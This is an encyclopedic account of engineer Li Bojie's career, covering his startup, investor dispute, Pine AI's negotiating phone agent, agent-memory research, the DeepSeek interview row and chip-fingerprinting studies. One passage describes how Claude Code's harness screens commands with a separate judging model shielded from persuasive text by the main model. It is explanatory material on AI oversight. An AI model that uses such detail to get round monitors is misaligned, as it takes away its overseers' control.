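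The main obstacle to useful agents was accuracy. Li's example was a manager who asks a company database for a department's average salary over the past ten months. The model translates the question into a database query and sometimes gets it wrong. The manager can't tell which answers are wrong, so the product is hard to sell. Li therefore thought agents of the time should assist people and leave the final work to them. Tools were another obstacle, because a model can read the instructions for three or five tools before each task, but not for ten thousand. It would have to learn during training how to choose and use them.

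Li thought useful AI was worth more because it was hard to charge even a dollar an hour for voice chat, while teaching, counselling or legal advice could bring in much more if the quality was good enough. He pointed to Character AI, which had tens of millions of users and little income. He put that income at tens of millions of dollars a month in the Zhihu transcript, but at a few hundred thousand in the longer essay. Only the lower figure really supports his point, and it fits his estimate of a few tens of thousands of paying users.

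Another speaker at the salon disagreed, saying that entertainment and companionship are basic human wants and that most of the largest internet businesses serve them. The speaker argued that people did not pay for AI companions because the companions were still bad. Li's sales fit the speaker's view better than Li's, since his company earned its money from anime avatars and voices for a companion app. But it sold both as a supplier and never showed that it could keep users with a companion of its own.

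### Li's verdict on his first company

In 2026 Li told 雷峰网 that he "did not really understand AI" in 2023 and knew many AI topics only at the level of popular science. He told Liang that he read two or three hundred papers in his first six months to catch up, but he learned only later how important some of the basic research was. He had interviewed at several companies building large models in 2023 and joined none of them. Looking back, he thought joining even one that later failed might have been better than founding his own company.

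He also said he had treated the startup like a job offer from a big company and had not considered how often startups fail. Yet his managers at Huawei had warned him that only about one in a hundred startups ever goes public, and in August 2023 he himself had explained to Bao Bao Ba 2022 that a founder stakes all their time and assets.

By late 2024, Li advised founders to begin with a side project and build a company around it only if people wanted it. He argued that founders who raise money and hire first feel pressure to find something big and end up competing with the largest firms. Li thinks he lost a year and a half to the venture, though he says he can now usually spot what is wrong with former Huawei colleagues' business plans.

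### The dispute with ABCDE Capital

Metagent eventually found an investor in ABCDE Capital, a fund for Web3 and early-stage technology companies co-founded by Du Jun, who also co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Huobi. On 7 July 2026, the day after Li complained publicly about his DeepSeek interview, Du called Li the founder with the least respect for contracts that the fund had ever worked with. According to iFeng Tech, Du said that Li and Zhuang had refused to share business and financial information, stopped replying when the fund asked for accounts, and then broken off contact, which he called fraud.

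Both men agree that the deal was for $1.5 million and that only $500,000 arrived. Du said the payment came on 26 February 2024 and that the rest depended on progress and on conditions in the agreement. IT之家's *前华为天才少年李博杰吐槽DeepSeek面试后遭投资人“反怼”* (2026) reports that Li answered Du that same evening, saying the company's shareholder table still gave ABCDE a stake based on the full sum. Li also said that the founders had cut their own pay and that the lack of money had held back hiring and development. Du replied that the team had not made enough progress and had gone ten months without providing financial statements.

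Li told 紫牛新闻 that he and Zhuang had kept the investor informed of progress, that the board had approved his departure, and that he had handed over his work (*华为"天才少年"、AI创业者李博杰回应DeepSeek面试争议和过往融资质疑*, 2026). He also said that he and Zhuang had put in their own money to keep the company running. That shortage of cash is hard to reconcile with revenue of several million dollars, unless most of the revenue came later or was immediately spent on costs.

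Neither side has published the agreement. It would show what ABCDE had to pay and when, and whether the updates Li describes met the company's duty to report its finances.

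## Pine AI, the DeepSeek interview and independent research, 2024–2026

In June 2024, four months before he left his own startup, Li began advising Pine AI, a company whose agent phones businesses for consumers. He became its chief scientist in January 2025 according to his CV, or in February according to the company's chief technology officer.

Li did not found Pine. 雷峰网 names the founders as Wei Ke (Stanley Wei), the chief executive, and Sun Yurun (Vincent Sun), the chief technology officer, who had worked together at the communications company Agora. Sun had also studied at USTC, some years ahead of Li, and Li initially joined in exchange for a stake in the company. But iFeng Tech reported in July 2026 that Logenic AI had turned into Pine AI and that Li was a co-founder. Li contributed to the confusion by giving his title as "Co-Founder & Chief Scientist" in his September 2025 slides,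 *Two Clouds Over Agents* (Li, 2025). His April 2026 slides list him only as "Chief Scientist".

### How Pine's agent negotiates

In the United States, a customer service call can mean half an hour on hold and then an hour or more of argument. Pine's agent handles these calls for customers, including calls about medical bills, phone charges, subscriptions and hotel refunds. It checks medical bills item by item for mistakes such as a double charge for anaesthesia. 雷峰网 reports that the agent once halved a customer's surgery bill of more than $9,000.

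Before calling a company, the agent needs the details the company uses to confirm the customer's identity, such as an address, an order number or the last four digits of a credit card. On its first call to a company, it may not know which details it needs, so it has to hang up, ask the customer and call again. Li wanted the agent to remember what the company required and ask the next customer for it in advance. Some companies refuse to cancel a service by phone and send callers to an online form. The agent can fill in the form, but it should not have to repeat the useless call for every new customer.

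The hardest part for the agent is making decisions during the call. If the company's representative offers extra features for ten dollars more, a model that answers immediately may accept, but one that reasons through the offer may need tens of seconds, which is too long to stay silent on the phone. Pine therefore uses two models. The fast one speaks to the representative, and when it detects an important decision, it stalls by asking for details or a cheaper option. Meanwhile, the slow one evaluates the offer and sends back a decision, which the fast one has to work naturally into the conversation.

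The fast model needs training to identify which decisions matter, because an agent that stalled at every sentence would never finish a call. It also needs training to handle familiar cases alone. Google DeepMind had described a similar design in late 2024, with a "Talker" and a "Reasoner".

In his CV, Li lists three main pieces of work at Pine: the voice system, a framework that lets agents learn from past tasks, and the infrastructure that connects them to thousands of simultaneous conversations on Telegram and WhatsApp. He says the voice system answers in less than a second, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for the usual chain of separate models.

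In the March 2026 version of the CV, Li also says that Pine succeeded in 93 per cent of its negotiations and saved consumers more than $37 million. Undated slides from one of his talks give company figures with the same success rate but savings of "$3M+". Pine may have grown a great deal between the two, but no outside source supports either total, and Li does not define a successful negotiation. By March the company had raised $25 million.

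### Two unsolved problems

In June 2026 Li gave a keynote in Shenzhen at a conference on Flink, open-source software that processes data as it arrives. He called the published version *The Two Clouds of AI Agents* (2026), after Lord Kelvin's remark in 1900 that two clouds hung over physics. Li's two clouds are that agents cannot interact with the world in real time and that they do not learn from experience. He had been making this argument since at least June 2025, when he said in a talk that the ideas were not originally his and pointed to an influential essay by Yao Shunyu, then a researcher at OpenAI.

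The first problem is easiest to see when an agent operates a computer. It usually takes a screenshot, thinks, performs one action and starts again. Each round takes three to five seconds, so the agent can't follow a video and misses a warning that appears for one second between screenshots.

Li's team built AOI, an interface that continues monitoring between an agent's actions. It saves a new image only when the picture changes, while another model transcribes speech. The agent still acts only about once every five seconds, but it can now take account of what happened in between.

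Li also argued that engineers still design audio and video links for human eyes and ears, even when the receiver is a model. His project Sema sends the meaning the model needs and leaves out detail that only a person would use.

Li proposed splitting conversations between a fast and a slow model, as Pine did for phone calls. While a user is still describing the kind of job candidate they want, for example, the slow model can start analysing the request and searching. The fast model then starts the answer and keeps the conversation going until the slow one has more to add.

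His team studied how the two models should communicate by having them play the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which a player has to dodge within a few hundred milliseconds but also needs a plan to get through the maze. They kept both models fixed and changed only the connection between them. The slow model sent either written advice or a vector, a list of numbers taken from its internal calculations. Neither model played well alone, but together they could react and plan. The vector could carry more information than text, but it did not always work better. Li concluded that developers should check whether slow thinking helps with the task before choosing a connection.

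The second problem, learning from experience, is largely a question of where an agent keeps what it has learned. Li described four methods.

**User as Code** stores facts about a user as a program. If someone has taken 100 flights and asks how many went to Japan, a model working from written notes has to read them all and sometimes miscounts. A database would count correctly, but its designer would need to know in advance what kinds of information to store. Li let the model write its own data structures in code, since it is good at programming. An ordinary interpreter then does the counting, and the code can also check for conflicts between records. Li said this performed almost as well on standard memory tests as giving the model the whole conversation history.

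**Programmable KV** avoids reprocessing the same material. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. Li's team computes these results once for a long set of instructions, then inserts them into later prompts after adjusting them for their new position. For instructions of length *L*, this reduces the work from the order of *L*² to the order of *L*.

Changing a stored fact is harder because later parts of the cache already hold conclusions based on it. If a bank balance changes, for example, replacing the old number leaves those conclusions in place. The team instead adds a correction at the end of the prompt, telling the model to change X to Y, which keeps the cache valid. In a test, the system could reuse 98.5 per cent of its cached material, compared with 1 per cent when it edited the beginning of the prompt, and it handled up to 14.5 times as many requests.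 These are the most precise results in the talk, but editing the beginning is a weak baseline because it makes nearly everything after the edit unusable.

**User as Engram** stores facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It builds on Engram, DeepSeek's memory design, which works like a large lookup table. The model turns the last few tokens into an address and reads what is stored there. Each user's facts go into separate slots, so a person's memories can be combined with their family's or company's as long as the addresses do not collide. Li thought the method would also suit memories that are hard to put into words, such as the faces of ten people the user met that day.

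**PreAct** lets an agent reuse skills it has learned. The first time an agent adds a contact on a phone, for example, it works out each step by looking at the screen. PreAct turns the successful run into a small program that lists what should be on the screen at each step and what to do next. The next time, the agent runs the program without calling the large model at every step. If an expected page doesn't appear, the agent goes back to working out the steps from the screen.

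Li told the audience that a system's performance often depends on how it interacts with the world and represents information, rather than on the model's ability. He had made much the same argument in April, using someone else's product as an example.

### The harness

A harness is the software around a model that makes it work as an agent. Fortune (2026) describes the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as software that instructs the model how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. Anthropic accidentally published the harness's source code at the end of March 2026. Li (2026) went through the code and argued in an essay published on 2 April that the main difficulty in building agents lies outside the model.

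His formula was

Agent = Model + Harness

Li divided the harness into two parts. One is the environment, which gives the model the tools, memory and information it needs to get something done. The other consists of constraints, checks and ways of recovering from mistakes. Li (2026) joked in *从 Claude Code 看 Harness Engineering* ("Harness Engineering Seen Through Claude Code") that context and tools alone make an out-of-control genius, while constraints alone make something safe and useless.

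The basic agent loop of calling a tool and reading the result fits into fewer than ten lines of code. By Li's count, Claude Code's loop takes 1,700 lines, in a product of about 510,000. Most of the extra code in the loop handles things that can go wrong.

Permissions are one example. Before Claude Code runs a command, it can apply fixed rules, the user's own checks and the known properties of the tool. If these don't determine whether to allow the command, a second model judges whether it is safe. This model receives only the proposed actions, not the main model's prose, so an attacker cannot sway its decision by getting the main model to write a persuasive argument. If it repeatedly rejects commands, the system asks the user.

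When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code tries to compress it, and it stops after three failures in a row to avoid retrying endlessly. According to a comment in the code, some sessions had failed more than 50 times in a row, one of them 3,272 times, and these failures had wasted about 250,000 calls to the model per day.

Li's best evidence that a harness matters came from the software company LangChain. By changing only the harness around a model, LangChain raised its score on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent and moved it from below 30th place into the top five. This result shows that a better harness can greatly improve one model's score, but it does not support Li's broader prediction that models will become interchangeable and companies will compete mainly on what they build around them.

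The essay is weaker on the leak itself. Li thought it 55 per cent likely that Anthropic's engineers had leaked the code on purpose. Part of his evidence was a hidden joke feature containing the date 1 April 2026, which he took to be the day of the leak. Fortune had already reported the leak on 31 March, so the dates could match only in a time zone where it was already 1 April.

Li's blog is not always a reliable guide to his views in this period, because AI wrote some of it. A February 2026 report on the permissions, collaboration and employment of AI agents appears under his name, but it is poor evidence of what he thinks, because he labels it as entirely the work of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using an Anthropic model. For a short talk in March, he asked an agent to pick the most contrarian ideas from his blog. He presented the resulting slides himself and says he did not change a character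 of them.

### The DeepSeek interview

By the summer of 2026 Li wanted to join a company that trained foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. He told 紫牛新闻 that small teams working only on applications were limited in what they could achieve. Existing models had mostly been good enough for his team's agents, but more and more of the remaining problems came from the models themselves. He believed he could learn what the industry knew about large models only at a company that trained them.

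This seems to contradict his April essay, but the essay also contains a reason for the move. Li pointed out that Anthropic could see where its model failed in Claude Code and train the next one to do better, while a small company using somebody else's model can improve only the harness. He also had a more personal reason. In January he had written that he seemed to know an author of nearly every well-known technical report but had produced nothing himself.

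He applied to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose work he admired most, and kept waiting for it after other companies made him offers. On 6 July he complained on social media that it was the least professional company he had ever interviewed with. He said the company took about half a month to arrange an interview after he passed the written test, and that an interviewer then arrived late.

In the second round, by Li's account, the interviewers said that what he described were "research problems" and kept asking what the real engineering challenge was. He was using two monitors for the coding test. An interviewer noticed him looking to the left, accused him of copying code and said the interview could not continue unless he proved he hadn't. Li thought that was impossible and ended the interview. He complained to the personnel department and through a recruiter, but had received no answer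 by the time he spoke to 紫牛新闻 on 8 July.

DeepSeek had still not commented publicly two days later, when iFeng Tech published interviews with other recent candidates. One said the personnel department had mixed up the details of the job, and another complained of a slow process and unanswered messages. Several others found the company quick, fair and professional. One woman said her interviewer had discussed her paper and suggested improvements she had not thought of. She suspected that DeepSeek wanted people to do hands-on work while Li was looking for a senior position.

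Going by these accounts, DeepSeek was plausibly badly organised in some cases, but none of the candidates was present at Li's interview, and he is the only source for the accusation of cheating. The questions about engineering are easier to explain, since a researcher familiar with the company told iFeng Tech that DeepSeek valued infrastructure almost as highly as research. Li had expected a company devoted to research, but he had spent most of his career on infrastructure and should have had plenty to say about it.

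The complaint spread widely, helped by his Genius Youth label and his former investor's attack on him. Li later told 雷峰网 that he had expected only a few friends to see the post, since hardly anyone read what he wrote about technology. He did not exactly regret it and said he couldn't help complaining. He still considered DeepSeek very impressive, though perhaps lacking some skill in hiring.

### The book and independent research

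Li released his free book on agents, 《深入理解 AI Agent》 ("Understanding AI Agents in Depth"), in the weeks after the dispute, according to 雷峰网. His website lists it under 2025, which may be when he began putting it online. The book comes with 95 experiments for readers to run. Li had previously translated *Hands-On Large Language Models*, a textbook by Jay Alammar and Maarten Grootendorst, into Chinese.

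On 13 November Li published a study of which chips developers had used to create the initial weights of open AI models. This matters politically because the United States restricts sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Will DePue had introduced the method the day before in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Li rebuilt it without DePue's code.

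A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Before training starts, a program fills them with random-looking values that it calculates from a starting number. On a graphics chip, the program divides this work among thousands of threads that run at the same time, and the arrangement of the values also depends on how many threads there are. PyTorch, the software most developers use, uses every thread the chip has, and that number differs between generations of chips.

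Training changes most of the weights but can leave some at their original random values. An investigator can try different starting numbers and thread counts to look for a combination that reproduces those values. The matching thread count points to a type of chip.

Li scanned 265 models and got a reading for 185. Of these, 128 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, 27 the older A100 and 25 the newer Blackwell class. The Blackwell group included the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, as well as models from Nvidia and IBM. Three models matched AMD chips, one matched the older Nvidia V100, and one had a mixture of two thread counts. Because companies reuse weights and build on each other's models, the 185 releases come from only 125 separate starting points.

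For 152 of the models, the reading came from unchanged weights, the strongest evidence. Another 28 readings came from weights that training had changed, four from weights in which only the plus and minus signs remained, and one from a related release. Li and DePue agreed on the class of chip for 65 models and disagreed on none.

Their agreement makes a programming mistake unlikely, but both men used the same method and would share any flaw in it. DePue's team also reproduced the patterns of DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips, which is better evidence that the method works. The meaning of the result is less certain. Unemployment Labs concluded that four Chinese companies had gained access to Blackwell chips, and thought they had probably trained on them too. Li was more cautious and stressed that a reading does not show where the training took place or who owned the hardware.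 A Chinese company could, for example, have rented the chips abroad.

On 21 November Li published another investigation, on whether aircraft noise can reveal where someone made a recording. Most small planes broadcast their position, and public records log it to the second, so the sound of a passing plane can be compared with known flights. The method ranked the right region first for 13 of 14 groups of eight one-hour recordings from rural Australia. With sound replayed through Telegram and Google Meet, it found the right metropolitan area for two of four places on each app, a sample Li called tiny.

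He also returned to RDMA, the technique for reading another computer's memory that he had worked on since his doctorate. He and his colleagues wrote a paper for ATC '26, a computer-systems conference, about what happens when the requested data is not ready in memory. Operating systems divide memory into pages and may move a page to disk when space runs short. If a program needs a page that is in memory but not yet mapped to an address, the operating system can map it in a few microseconds. When a network card has the same problem during an RDMA request, the delay is about 2 milliseconds on one Nvidia card and 16 on its successor, and every other request on the connection has to wait.

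The team's solution is to hide missing pages from the card. When a page is missing, the hardware that translates addresses for the card supplies a substitute page filled with 0xDEADBEEF, a pattern programmers often use to mark invalid memory. The card sends this page as normal data, and the computer that requested it detects from the pattern that the real page was missing. Other requests do not get stuck behind it, and the method works on existing network cards. Li's CV lists a similar feature among his work on Unified Bus. That feature let computers use RDMA without keeping all the shared memory permanently in place.

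### Present role

By 22 November 2026, Li was describing himself on his website as an independent researcher and former chief scientist of Pine AI, although the page's heading still gave his old title. It is unclear exactly when he left. The title page of *AI Agent* (Li, 2026), the slides for his June keynote, gave only his name and website, but 雷峰网 reported on 2 September that he was advising Pine and still acting as its chief scientist, so he probably gave up the post in the autumn. He had talked to other employers over the summer, and told 雷峰网 that some hesitated because they feared hiring him would put them in the headlines too.
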